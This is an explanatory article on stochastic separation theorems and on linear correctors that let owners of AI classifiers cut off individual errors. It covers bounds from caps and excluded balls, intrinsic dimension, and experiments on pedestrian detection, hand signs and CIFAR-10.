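An owner who finds a new error can add another corrector. In a cascade, the classifier and its first corrector form the system to be corrected, and the second corrector checks the outputs that system lets through. Each new cut leaves the earlier fixes in place.

False alarms also persist through the cascade and accumulate. If 25 correctors each cancelled 2.1% of true detections, as the spherical caps did, together they could cancel from 2.1% to more than half, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. A long cascade is safe only if each cut has a false-alarm rate very close to zero.

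Using two neurons and flagging a case only if both fire can reduce false alarms. In the two-feature example, suppose the classifier is also right on a new case at (12, 9). Its whitened coordinates are (0.5, 4) and it scores 8.25, so the first cut wrongly flags it. A second neuron with weights (2, −0.5), at right angles to the first neuron's (0.5, 2), gives the error a score of 0 and the new case a score of −1. If the second neuron fires only above −0.5, the pair still flags the error but accepts the new case.

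Two neurons can isolate any point in a finite set, as long as no other point coincides with it. Their boundaries only need to form a wedge thin enough to contain that point alone. But Gorban and colleagues require the boundaries to meet at right angles, because with a very thin wedge, a slight change in either neuron's weights could stop the pair from isolating the point. With *n* features, the second neuron can then almost always exclude up to *n* − 1 correct answers that the first has flagged by mistake. They calculated that for 30 features the pair keeps working on much larger sets of cases than a single neuron does, but they did not test pairs in the pedestrian experiment.

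### Correcting ensembles

In *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the group (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to a classifier with far more errors. Their method first centres and whitens the data and sorts the errors into clusters of nearby points. It then computes one Fisher cut per cluster and discards any cut whose threshold is too close to the centre, because it would catch too many right answers. The ensemble flags a case if any remaining cut does. A second version of the algorithm gives each cut a partner meant to release the right answers it has caught.

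They tested both versions on an Inception network that recognized the hand signs for the digits 0 to 9. It classified 82.4% of 10,000 new images correctly. The 1,760 errors were spread very unevenly across the signs, with 10 for zero and 410 for four. They built the ensembles from 6,592 right answers and 1,408 errors, and kept the other 1,648 and 352 for testing. They reduced the feature vectors to 174 principal components, less than a tenth of their original length.

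Each cut covered about 19 errors on average with 76 groups and about five with 298. On the data used to build them, the ensembles removed more errors as the number of groups rose, and the paired version cancelled almost no correct answers. On the test images, adding groups soon stopped helping, and the paired version lost most of its advantage. Tyukin and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the extra cuts fit details of particular errors that did not recur. Most of the errors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so a cut built for one group was unlikely to catch new errors.

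The ensembles still removed a substantial share of the errors on new images when the network answered every case or withheld only its least confident answers. The paper presents these results as curves, without exact rates.

*Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) describes a related experiment on the Nottingham video. A larger network checked the reports of a small pedestrian detector with 2,016 features, labelling about 2,000 as true and 800 as false. The researchers built 30 cuts, each covering about 25 errors, from 90% of the false reports and from pictures of pedestrians in the detector's training data. They repeated this with ten different splits.

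The corrected detector was close to perfect on the false reports used to build the cuts. On the remaining 10%, its precision (the share of reported pedestrians that were real) improved only slightly. Single cuts also lost a few true detections, which pairs of cuts recovered. The unseen errors came from the same 435 frames as the errors used to build the cuts, so a new street would probably be a harder test.

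Preparing the data took 23.5 seconds on a laptop. Building the cuts then took 1 millisecond, or 24 milliseconds for pairs, whereas retraining the small detector took several minutes.

Tyukin and colleagues also tried to recover pedestrians that the small detector had missed. They collected 717 image crops that it had narrowly rejected, of which the larger network labelled 307 as pedestrians and 410 as something else. They then built a single cut from one of the missed pedestrians and varied its threshold. The loosest threshold recovered 137 of the 307 pedestrians but also accepted 169 of the 410 other crops, which is hardly better than choosing at random. A much stricter threshold recovered 8 pedestrians and accepted 2 other crops. The strictest recovered one pedestrian, presumably the example used to build the cut, and accepted no other crops.

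Later correctors have kept the linear cut but added steps before it. *Agile gesture recognition for capacitive sensing devices* (2023) describes a gesture recognizer with five labels and 20 possible confusions between them. A first model predicts which of ten observed types of error may have occurred, and a separate corrector handles that type. In 2024, Tyukin and colleagues reduced 512 activations to 14 principal components, which kept 99.87% of the variance, and still used Fisher weights for the cut.

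## Why one point can be cut off from a billion others

In the pedestrian experiment, each of 25 Fisher cuts removed one false alarm and kept all 114,000 true detections. Among 114,000 random dots on a sheet of paper, a typical dot has others on every side. Any line through it leaves thousands of dots on both sides, so no line can separate it from the rest. A line can isolate a dot only if the dot lies outside the convex hull of the others, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. In high dimensions, nearly every point of a random cloud can lie outside the hull of the others. The explanation starts with where the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies.

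### Volume near the surface

Multiplying every length in an *n*-dimensional shape by *r* multiplies its volume by *r*ⁿ. A ball of radius 0.8 therefore fills 0.8ⁿ of a ball of radius 1, which is 64% in two dimensions, 51% in three, 11% in ten and about 0.0014% in 50. So a random point in a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1 is almost certain to lie more than 0.8 from the centre.

This is an example of measure concentration, the tendency of high-dimensional random points to lie almost entirely in thin regions. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) connects it with Gibbs's work on statistical physics and Lévy's discovery that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The equator can be chosen at right angles to any direction, so two random directions in a high-dimensional space are typically nearly at right angles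 to each other. The inner product of two random vectors of length 1 in *n* dimensions is typically about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.14 in 50 dimensions.

Suppose an error *x* lies near the surface, and a cut crosses the line from the centre to *x* at right angles, four-fifths of the way out. Another random point falls beyond the cut only if it lies at least 0.8 from the centre in the direction of *x*. That is more than five times the typical distance in that direction, so a billion random points may include none beyond the cut.

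### A bound from caps

In 2016, Gorban and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. They considered one random point *x* and *M* others, all independent and uniform in a ball of radius 1. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a depth ε between 0 and 1. The point *x* lies within ε of the surface with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. Place a hyperplane at right angles to the line from the centre to *x*, at distance 1 − ε from the centre. It slices off a cap that contains *x*.
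3. By Pythagoras, the flat base of the cap has radius ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²). The cap fits inside half a ball of that radius, so it fills at most ½ρⁿ of the whole ball.
4. Each other point misses the cap with probability at least 1 − ½ρⁿ, and all *M* miss it with probability at least (1 − ½ρⁿ)ᴹ.

Together these give

probability that the cut isolates *x* ≥ (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × (1 − ½ρⁿ)ᴹ

With *n* = 50 and ε = 1/5, ρ is 3/5. The chance that *x* lies too close to the ball's center for the cap is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. The cap fills at most about four trillionths of the ball, so if there are a billion other points, the average number that fall in it is at most about 0.004. The probability of separating *x* from all of them is therefore at least about 0.996.

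The depth can be chosen freely. A shallower cap contains fewer of the other points but is more likely to exclude *x*. A depth of about 0.165 is close to the best compromise here and raises the bound to about 0.9998.

For a fixed probability, the number of other points can grow roughly as (1/ρ)ⁿ once the dimension is high enough. At a depth of 1/5, each extra dimension multiplies the number by 5/3, so ten extra dimensions multiply it by about 165.

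The bound also applies to points spread uniformly through an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), because rescaling the axes turns the ellipsoid into a ball, keeps flat cuts flat and preserves volume ratios. Whitening does this rescaling in the Fisher recipe, which helps explain why the pedestrian filters worked so much better with whitening.

An owner who expects to correct many errors one at a time may want every point in the cloud to be separable from all the others. This requirement is much stronger, because the number of pairs that could fail grows with the square of the number of points. For 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, the 2016 bound gives a probability above 0.985 that every point is separable. In 100 dimensions, *Stochastic Separation Theorems* gives a probability above 0.99 for 2.7 million points.

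A second neuron makes it possible to separate a single error from more points. With 7 × 10¹⁶ other points in 100 dimensions, if the first neuron makes a cut about 0.71 from the centre, the cap beyond it would contain at most 31 of them on average. A second neuron at right angles to the first can almost always exclude up to 99 such points, and the probability that the pair fails is below 5 in a billion.

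### A bound from excluded balls

The cap argument needs all the points to be random. In their 2018 paper, Gorban and colleagues gave a different argument in which only the error has to be. Let *x* be the error and *y* a right answer, both measured from the centre of the data. The Fisher cut with threshold α fails to separate them if

*x*·*y* ≥ α(*x*·*x*)

Dividing by α and completing the square turns this into

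‖*x* − *y*/(2α)‖ ≤ ‖*y*‖/(2α)

where ‖ ‖ means length. For a given right answer *y*, then, the errors that the cut cannot separate from it fill a ball centred at *y*/(2α). At α = 1, this excluded ball has the line from the data's centre to *y* as its diameter.

If *y* lies in a ball of radius 1, its excluded ball has a radius of at most 1/(2α) and so fills at most (1/(2α))ⁿ of the volume. The excluded balls of *M* right answers fill at most *M* times as much, even if none of them overlap. For an error placed uniformly at random,

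probability of failure ≤ *M*/(2α)ⁿ

For a billion right answers in 50 dimensions, the threshold makes an enormous difference:

| Threshold α | Upper limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000009 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 |
| 0.8 | 0.062 |
| 0.7 | above 1, so no guarantee |

Lowering α lets the cut catch near-copies of the error, but the data then need more dimensions for the same safety. At α = 0.8, it takes 74 dimensions rather than 50 to bring the limit back below one in a million. At α = ½ or less, this argument gives no guarantee in any dimension.

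The cap argument gave a failure limit of 0.4% for a cut 0.8 of the way out, compared with 6% here. The cap's cut stays at that distance, but the Fisher cut at α = 0.8 moves inward if the error lies closer to the centre.

The right answers can be arranged in any way inside the ball, as long as their positions do not depend on *x*. They can form tight clusters, lie along a line or repeat one another. This is useful for correctors, because right answers often come from a stream that changes over time or from video frames that resemble their neighbours. The right answers can also include ones the classifier has not yet given, so under these conditions the cut should cause very few false alarms in future.

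All the randomness has to come from the error *x*, but its distribution need not be uniform. The theorem allows the probability density of *x* to be up to *K*/*r*ⁿ times the uniform density, where *K* is a constant and *r* lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The upper bound on the probability of failure is then *MK*/(2*r*α)ⁿ.

Grechuk and colleagues calculate this for α = 0.8, *r* = 0.75 and *K* = 1. In 100 dimensions, the cut separates the error from any 828,180 points with 99% probability, even when the density is 3.1 trillion times the uniform density. In 50 dimensions, the guarantee covers only 91 points.

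A uniform distribution in a ball with three-quarters of the radius already reaches the allowed factor of 3.1 trillion. If the errors occupied a ball with half the radius, the theorem would give no guarantee. At α = 1, a single right answer at the surface excludes a ball of exactly that size. If all the errors fell inside it, the Fisher cut would fail every time, in any number of dimensions.

### Simulations

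Gorban and colleagues also tested other shapes of cloud in 2016. They generated 10,000 random points, built the α = 1 cut for each point and counted how many cuts isolated their target. They ran the test 50 times for a uniform distribution in a cube and 50 times for a Gaussian, the bell-shaped normal distribution, in each of five dimensions. The table gives the median share of points that the cuts isolated, next to the lower bound for a uniform ball:

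| Dimension | Cube | Gaussian | Bound for a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

In a square, the rule isolates about four points in 10,000. In a 30-dimensional cube, it isolates all but about eight, and in a 30-dimensional Gaussian cloud, all but about 180. The rule tried only one hyperplane per point, so a better choice might have isolated some of the points it missed. The values in the last column are not guaranteed for the cube or the Gaussian cloud, and in ten dimensions the results for both are well below them.

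The early formulas for such shapes were far too conservative for practical use. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* gives a bound for points in a cube with independent coordinates. For 20,000 uniform points, this bound reaches 99% only at about 4,500 dimensions. In the simulations with half as many points, 30 dimensions were enough. The 2017 paper describes its estimates as far from optimal and presents the exponential growth as the main result.

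### What was already known

Mathematicians discovered the basic effect long before anyone applied it to correctors. In 1988, Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved that if up to *c* × 2^(*n*/2) points are drawn uniformly at random from an *n*-dimensional ball, where *c* is between 0 and 1, then every point is a corner of the convex hull with probability above 1 − *c*². With *c* = 0.1 and 100 dimensions, about 10¹⁴ points can all be corners with 99% probability. They also showed that the true limit on the number of points cannot be much higher.

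David Donoho and Jared Tanner proved a similar result for Gaussian points in 2009 and described it as one of three surprises of high-dimensional geometry. They noticed that the effect seemed to occur for many other distributions and asked which ones.

The earlier results show that a separating hyperplane exists, but not how to find it. In 2016, Gorban and colleagues showed that the one-step Fisher formula usually finds one, a result they call "surprise number four". Grechuk and colleagues later calculated that, for points drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, the formula separates up to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ points with 99% probability. This is about the same number as Bárány and Füredi's result gives for the best possible hyperplanes.

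That figure is also about 60 million times the 2.7 million points of the 2017 paper, but most of the gain comes from moving the cut. The 2017 calculation used a cut about 0.71 of the way out, while the later one used a cut through the point itself. With the cut at the same position as in 2017 (α = 0.71), the later formula gives about 4.7 million points.

*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) describes the effect as a kind of convexity that random samples have with high probability. It lists error correction, estimating intrinsic dimension and learning from few examples among the effect's uses.

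### Which distributions behave this way

Real feature vectors do not fill a ball evenly, so the results matter only if they extend to other distributions. Grechuk and colleagues give two informal conditions for this. The distribution should have no heavy tails, so extremely distant points should be very rare. It should also have no clumps, which are regions of tiny volume that hold a large share of the probability.

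One family that meets both conditions well enough is the log-concave distributions, for which the negative logarithm of the density is a convex function. These distributions have a single peak or plateau and fall away at least exponentially. They include the Gaussian, the exponential and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. For independent, whitened points from a log-concave distribution, Gorban and colleagues proved in 2018 that Fisher cuts separate every point with high probability if

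*M* ≤ *k* exp(*c*√*n*)

where *k* and *c* are positive constants that depend only on the desired probability. The square root makes this much weaker than the result for a ball. With *n* in place of √*n*, doubling the dimension would square the exponential factor, but here squaring it takes four times the dimension.

Grechuk and colleagues show that no proof can do much better for the whole family. In their counterexample, each coordinate independently follows a two-sided exponential distribution. Occasionally, the same coordinate is larger than √*n* in *x* and larger than 3√*n* in *y*. That coordinate alone can push their inner product above the squared length of *x*, so the cut fails. The probability of this shrinks only exponentially in √*n*. Strongly log-concave distributions, whose tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's, rule this out and restore growth of the form exp(*cn*).

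The broadest condition answers Donoho and Tanner's question. Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, call it "smeared absolute continuity", or SmAC. It requires constants *A* > 0, *B* between 0 and 1, and *K* > 0 that work in every dimension. Take any convex region *S* that fills at most *A*ⁿ of the unit ball. Given the positions of all the other points, each point must satisfy

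probability of landing in the ball but outside *S* ≥ 1 − *KB*ⁿ

An exponentially small part of the ball can hold only a little probability. The convex hull of the other points fills only an exponentially small part, even with exponentially many corners, provided the number of corners grows slowly enough. A new point therefore almost always lands outside the hull, so a hyperplane can separate it from the others.

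This theorem has two practical weaknesses. It shows only that a hyperplane exists, so the owner might have to search for it with a support vector machine. The guaranteed number of points also grows by at most 5% per dimension, so in 100 dimensions the guarantee covers at most 131 points. The theorem identifies the kind of data for which separation works but is little help in deciding how many dimensions a corrector needs.

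### The best possible numbers

Grechuk and colleagues wanted bounds that engineers could use, so they started from *f*, the probability that a Fisher cut fails for one random pair of points. A cloud of *M* points has *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of failures is *M*(*M* − 1)*f*. If that number is below 0.01, the cuts separate every point from all the others with probability above 99%. For independent points from the same distribution, the exact value of *f* gives the exact *M* at which the expected number of failures reaches 0.01.

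For a uniform ball at α = 1, *f* is exactly ½ × 2⁻ⁿ. For a Gaussian it is close to 2^(−*n*/2)/√(π*n*), which shrinks much more slowly. The table shows how many points Fisher cuts can separate from one another with 99% probability at α = 1:

| Distribution | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Uniform in a cube | 11,578 | 1.3 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
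| Gaussian | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Exponential, the same in every direction | 249 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Any log-concave density that depends only on distance from the centre | 3 | 109 | 120,260 |

The ball, Gaussian and exponential rows come from exact formulas. The growth rate in the cube row, about 26% per dimension, is the best possible. The last row is a guarantee for every member of a family, and most members probably exceed it.

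Gaussian points also lie near a sphere, but in a thicker shell. In 50 dimensions their lengths vary by about 10%, compared with 2% for points in a uniform ball. If *x* is unusually short, its cut is close to the centre and many other points lie beyond it.

The figure of a billion in 50 dimensions therefore depends on assuming that the data are spread uniformly in a ball. With Gaussian data, a cut made to separate one error would leave an average of about 2.3 of the billion right answers on the same side as the error. Reducing that average to 0.004 takes about 68 dimensions. That is still a modest number, but the data must have that many effective dimensions, and real feature vectors usually have far fewer effective dimensions than entries.

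The new formulas also give stronger guarantees for data in a cube whose coordinates are independent but follow unknown distributions. In 500 dimensions, with the largest possible spread in every coordinate, the 2017 formula guaranteed separation for only 141 points, while the 2020 formula guarantees it for 48.5 million. For points in a shell, Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020) improved the estimates in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, and Grechuk and colleagues then found the exact answer.

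### When points depend on one another

Most statistical theory assumes that data points are independent and come from one distribution. Gorban and colleagues write that real data practically never meet this assumption, and they credit Geoffrey Hinton with emphasizing this. The excluded-ball argument doesn't need the assumption to separate a single error, since the correctly classified points can be anywhere. Separating every point from the rest still requires each point to have a bounded density given the positions of all the others. With the earlier values α = 0.8 and *r* = 0.75, this version covers 910 points in 100 dimensions and 8.2 million in 200.

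Dependence can also prevent separation entirely. In an example from Grechuk and colleagues, *y* is a random corner of a cube, and *x* is a copy of *y* with each feature reset to the cube's central value with probability one half. Measured from the centre, every feature of *x* is either zero or equal to the same feature of *y*, so *x*·*y* = *x*·*x*. The α = 1 boundary through *x* therefore also passes through *y*, and the Fisher cut can never separate them. A damaged picture of a familiar object could have a similar relation to the original if the damage moved some of its features to their average values.

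A little independent noise can restore the guarantee, but only in very high dimensions. Suppose 100,000 points are placed anywhere in a ball of radius 1 − ε, and each is then moved to a random position within ε of where it was. With ε = 1/2, Fisher cuts separate all the moved points with at least 99.98% probability in 1,000 dimensions. With ε = 1/5, it takes 5,000 dimensions to reach 95%, and with ε = 1/10, it takes 20,000 to reach 96%. Each cut is centred on its point's original position, which the owner of a real classifier would have to estimate.

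Clusters are a more common form of structure. Grechuk and colleagues prove a separation theorem for mixtures of strongly log-concave distributions, whose components can each represent a cluster. The theorem requires the centre of every cluster to be closer to the overall centre than α times the average length of the points in any cluster. Clusters that are compact and far apart break this condition. For such data, Gorban and colleagues recommend finding the clusters first, assigning each new case to one of them and building a separate Fisher cut within each cluster.

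### Where real errors lie

The most important assumption for a corrector is that the error behaves like a fresh random point. The right answers can be arranged in almost any way, but the error's position must be random, spread out and unrelated to theirs. Real errors may not meet this condition, because a classifier often goes wrong near its decision boundary, where two labels are almost equally likely and where it also gets many cases right.

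A classifier might misread a smudged digit whose feature vector is exactly the average of those of a clear 4 and a clear 9, both of which it reads correctly. Any linear score for the smudged digit is then the average of the clear digits' scores. At least one clear digit must score as high as the smudged one, so no hyperplane can isolate the error, however many dimensions there are. Random points almost never land on such midpoints, but ambiguous cases may come close to them. Using a separate corrector for each predicted label could help. If the classifier reads the smudged digit as a 9, the corrector has to separate it only from real 9s, and the smudged digit may lie at the edge of that group.

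High dimension can also leave errors close to right answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that concentration can bring even a small set of errors close to many ordinary points, which is one reason classifiers are vulnerable to attack. It also notes that real images are not uniform on a sphere and may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions.

Some real errors behave as the theorems predict. The pedestrian network's false alarms were easy to cut off one at a time, and most of the hand-sign network's errors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, as random points would. But a false alarm caused by a shopfront may be much easier to isolate than a confusion between two similar hand signs. A classifier's owner cannot learn from the theorems whether its errors are easy to isolate, but can find out by building the cut and counting how many correct answers it flags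 in data not used to build it.

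## Whether a corrector catches errors it has not seen

A corrector that separates one known error from a billion correct answers fixes that error but may not catch new ones. The separation theorems describe points that lie far apart, and the corrector accepts a new error as correct if that error lies far from the known one. How often this happens depends on the effective dimension of the features.

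### The dimension of real features

The two tests that kept only 13 and 45 of the pedestrian detector's 4,096 dimensions are based on how much the data vary in each direction. In 2018, Gorban and colleagues instead measured dimension by how often Fisher cuts fail. They applied this method to Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people.

They used FaceNet, a neural network that gives similar vectors to photographs of the same person, to turn each picture into 128 numbers. They kept the 57 principal components with at least a tenth of the largest variance, whitened them and rescaled every vector to length 1. They then built a cut from each photograph and checked whether any other photograph fell beyond it:

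| Threshold α | Photographs with any other photograph beyond their cut | Photographs with a different person beyond their cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,826 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 475 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |

The last four failures came from two pairs of identical pictures that carried different names, which was a labelling mistake in the collection.

To convert such counts into a dimension, the researchers compared them with points spread uniformly over a sphere in *n* dimensions. There, the share of points beyond a cut is approximately

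*p* = (1 − α²)^((*n*−1)/2) / (α√(2π*n*))

At α = 0.8, the average share for the photographs was 0.0000758, which matches a sphere in about 16 dimensions. At α = 0.9, the average share matched a sphere in about 14 dimensions. By this measure, the data behaved as if it had about 14 to 16 dimensions, although it had 128 features and 57 components.

*Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis* (Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev, 2019) turned the comparison into a general method that solves the formula for *n*. It was one of the few methods tested that came close to the correct dimension for a 70-dimensional cube. The paper also explains why real data score low. The points may form a few clear clusters, lie near a low-dimensional surface, or show "fine-grained lumping", meaning many groups too small and unstable for ordinary clustering methods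 to find. An estimate that changes with α, as it did for the faces, is one sign of lumping.

The face data also show that a failed separation can be useful. At α = 0.8, the average cut had about one other photograph beyond it, for roughly 13,300 failures in total. All but about 40 of these involved two photographs of the same person. If a system had misidentified one of those photographs, a cut built from it would often have flagged other pictures of that person and almost nobody else.

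### The chance of catching the next error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning*, define dimension by the probability of such a failure. Draw two points, *x* and *y*, independently from the same distribution, and choose a centre *c*. The intrinsic dimension is the number *n* for which

probability that (*x* − *y*)·(*y* − *c*) ≥ 0 is 1/2^(*n*+1)

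The inequality holds when *x* lies on or beyond the α = 1 cut through *y*. (The paper calls the two points Fisher-separable in this case, but the cut fails to separate them.) The intrinsic dimension is exactly *d* for a uniform ball in *d* dimensions, but only about 28 for a 50-dimensional Gaussian, because the points' distances from the centre vary more. Two distinct points cannot each lie beyond the other's cut, so the probability that the inequality holds is at most one half, and the intrinsic dimension is never negative.

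Suppose the distribution is that of a classifier's errors, where *y* is the known error and *x* is the next one. The probability is then the fraction of new errors that the cut catches. If the errors have an intrinsic dimension of 50, the cut fixes the error it was built from but catches only about one new error in 2 quadrillion. At 16 dimensions, it catches one in 131,072.

False alarms depend on a second number, which Sutton and colleagues call relative intrinsic dimension. Here *y* is still a known error, but *x* is a right answer:

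probability that a right answer lies beyond the cut = 1/2^(relative dimension + 1)

The relative dimension has a minimum of −1, when the cut flags every right answer, and is infinite when the cut flags none. A good one-error corrector needs errors with a low intrinsic dimension among themselves and a high relative dimension to the right answers. If errors and right answers have the same distribution, the two dimensions are equal. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and the corrector does no better than flagging answers at random, even though it isolates its known error almost perfectly.

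Sutton and colleagues use two overlapping balls to show that a large number of dimensions does not settle the matter. Each ball has radius 1 and holds one class of points, spread uniformly. The best linear boundary lies midway between the two centres. The formula for the volume of a spherical cap gives the share of points on the correct side:

| Distance between centres | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
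|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 79% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the balls' centres are 2 apart, the balls do not overlap, so one dimension is enough to separate them. When the centres are 0.1 apart, almost a third of the points fall on the wrong side even in 100 dimensions. High dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for separating errors from right answers. It only magnifies an existing difference between the average error and the average right answer.

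Padding the feature vector can even reduce separability. Sutton and colleagues drew points uniformly from a ball and added products and powers of their coordinates as extra features. Separability improved up to a certain polynomial degree and then got worse, although the vectors kept getting longer.

### Learning from several errors

A corrector built from *k* known errors, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, can average their tests. It flags a new case *z* if the average of (*z* − *y*ᵢ)·(*y*ᵢ − *c*) is at least a threshold θ. On whitened data, this rule is the usual Fisher discriminant with the threshold written differently.

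Let *p* be the chance that a new error passes the test set by one known error. If it passes all *k* tests, the average must pass too, and if it fails all of them, the average must fail. From this, Sutton and colleagues derive

*p*ᵏ ≤ hit rate ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The same limits hold for the false-alarm rate if *p* is the chance that a right answer passes one test.

With ten known errors from a distribution of intrinsic dimension 10, and θ set to zero, *p* is 1/2,048 and the corrector catches at most 0.49% of new errors. The upper limit does not reach 50% until the corrector has about 1,420 known errors. It also applies to a cascade in which each known error has its own cut, so adding corrections one at a time does not avoid this limit.

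The lower limit is of little use here, since *p*¹⁰ is below 10⁻³². The gap between the two limits widens as *k* grows, and with thousands of known errors they give little information about how well the corrector will do.

### What a lower threshold buys

Lowering θ below zero, like lowering α below 1, moves the cut towards the centre, so it catches more new errors but also flags more right answers. For errors spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1, Sutton and colleagues show that in very high dimensions the hit rate is close to zero at any θ above −1 and close to one at any θ below it. At θ = −1, the cut for an error near the surface passes through the centre of the ball, so it flags half of the right answers if they fill the same ball.

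The trade is much better if the errors sit close together and away from the centre of the right answers. Suppose the right answers fill a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions. The errors either fill the same ball or form a cluster, a ball of radius 0.3 whose centre is 0.6 from the centre of the large one. The corrector makes a Fisher cut with threshold α from a single known error. The approximate results are:

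| Threshold α | Scattered errors: new errors caught | Clustered errors: new errors caught | Clustered errors: right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 1% | almost none |
| 0.8 | almost none | about half | 0.003% |
| 0.6 | 0.0002% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 8% | nearly all | 17% |

When errors are scattered, the corrector flags right answers at the same rate as errors, so it does no better than guessing in any row. When errors are clustered, one example error and a threshold of 0.6 are enough to catch nearly all the others.

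A short calculation explains the difference. Measure everything from the centre of the right answers, and write each error as *m* + *r*, where *m* is the centre of the error cluster and *r* is that error's own deviation. In high dimensions the deviations are nearly at right angles to one another and to *m*. The known error's typical inner products are therefore:

- with itself, about |*m*|² + |*r*|²
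- with another error from the cluster, about |*m*|²
- with a right answer, about 0

The threshold has to lie between the last two values. In the example, |*m*|² is 0.36 and |*r*|² is about 0.09, so a new error typically scores 0.36/0.45, or 80%, of the known error's score, and α = 0.8 therefore catches about half of new errors. For scattered errors, *m* is zero, so there is no gap between the two values for a threshold.

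More examples from the same cluster help because their deviations partly cancel in the average, which gives a better estimate of *m*. Averaging errors from unrelated clusters cancels the *m*'s along with the deviations, which is a reason to sort errors into groups before building any cuts.

### Separation theorems for clusters

In *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, Gorban and colleagues replace the points of the earlier theorems with clusters, which they call granules. In the simplest version, each granule is a ball of radius *R*, and the centres lie in a ball of radius 1. They ask whether a cut aimed at the centre of one granule can separate all of that granule from every other granule.

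The proof again uses excluded balls, but the limit on their radius grows from 1/(2α) to

ξ = 1/(2α) + *R*(1 + 1/α)

If the new granule's centre is random, with a density at most *K*/*r*ⁿ times the uniform density, the probability of failure is at most *K*(ξ/*r*)ⁿ for each existing granule. With α = 0.9, *R* = 0.1, *r* = 0.9 and *K* = 1, the theorem covers, with 99% probability, 30 granules in 50 dimensions and about 92,600 in 100 dimensions.

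These are numbers of clusters, and each cluster can contain any number of points. The theorem also assumes randomness across kinds of error rather than across individual errors. A new kind must appear in an unpredictable place, but errors of the same kind can be arbitrarily similar, and a corrector needs that similarity to generalize.

The theorem's guarantee holds only for small clusters. Even at α = 1, it gives no guarantee once *R* reaches 0.25. The cut still worked on a larger cluster in the 50-dimensional example. The theorem's limit is stricter because it requires the right result for every point in every granule, including the most untypical ones.

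Further theorems in the same paper allow elongated clusters, provided that they are long in only a few directions. Knowing a cluster's orientation must also leave its position uncertain. If a cluster stretches far enough towards the centre of the data, it reaches the centre, and no cut of this kind can separate it even from that one point. Gorban and colleagues describe their estimates for elongated clusters as far from sharp.

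*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* approaches the problem through manifolds, the curved surfaces that a network's feature vectors trace out when, for example, an object turns or its lighting changes. Its theorem concerns two classes of vectors with different means, which for a corrector could be one kind of error and the correct answers. Within each class, the vectors' entries must vary independently, and their total variance must stay below a fixed limit regardless of the number of entries.

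Under these conditions, a class has little spread when projected onto a random direction. If its total variance is *C* and its vectors have *n* entries, the variance along the direction averages *C*/*n*. By the theorem, a linear boundary separates the classes with high probability in high enough dimension, as long as their means stay apart along the chosen direction.

That last condition matters most. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the line between the means, so the gap between the projected means shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The bands narrow at the same rate, so extra dimensions don't make the classes easier to separate. The paper acknowledges that random directions nearly eliminate the gap, and suggests starting from the line between the means and adding some noise. But the narrow bands are guaranteed only for typical random directions. If the two means differ in a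 single entry with a fixed variance, adding more entries does not make the classes easier to separate along the line between the means.

Independence is also a strong assumption for hidden-layer activity, which was highly correlated in the pedestrian network. Projecting the activity onto principal components removes the correlation, but the new coordinates can still depend on one another.

### Multi-correctors

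The granule theorems suggest a design that Gorban and colleagues call a multi-corrector. Like the group's earlier correcting ensembles, it has one Fisher cut for each cluster of known errors, but it adds a dispatcher that sends each new case only to the corrector for the nearest cluster. Each cluster can have its own replacement rule. When the owner finds a new error, the dispatcher updates the clusters and only the relevant cut has to change.

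They tested a version of this on CIFAR-10. The base classifier was a small convolutional network trained on nine of the ten classes. It classified 84% of its training images and 73% of the test images correctly. This accuracy is low by current standards, but it provides plenty of errors. The feature vector's 393 entries were the nine output probabilities and the activations of three late layers. They reduced this vector to 20 principal components and used ten clusters.

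On test images, the multi-corrector caught about 70% of the errors and accepted about 70% of the right answers. At the network's 27% error rate, the corrector accepts about 59% of all answers (its coverage) and withholds the rest. About 14% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is roughly half the network's original error rate.

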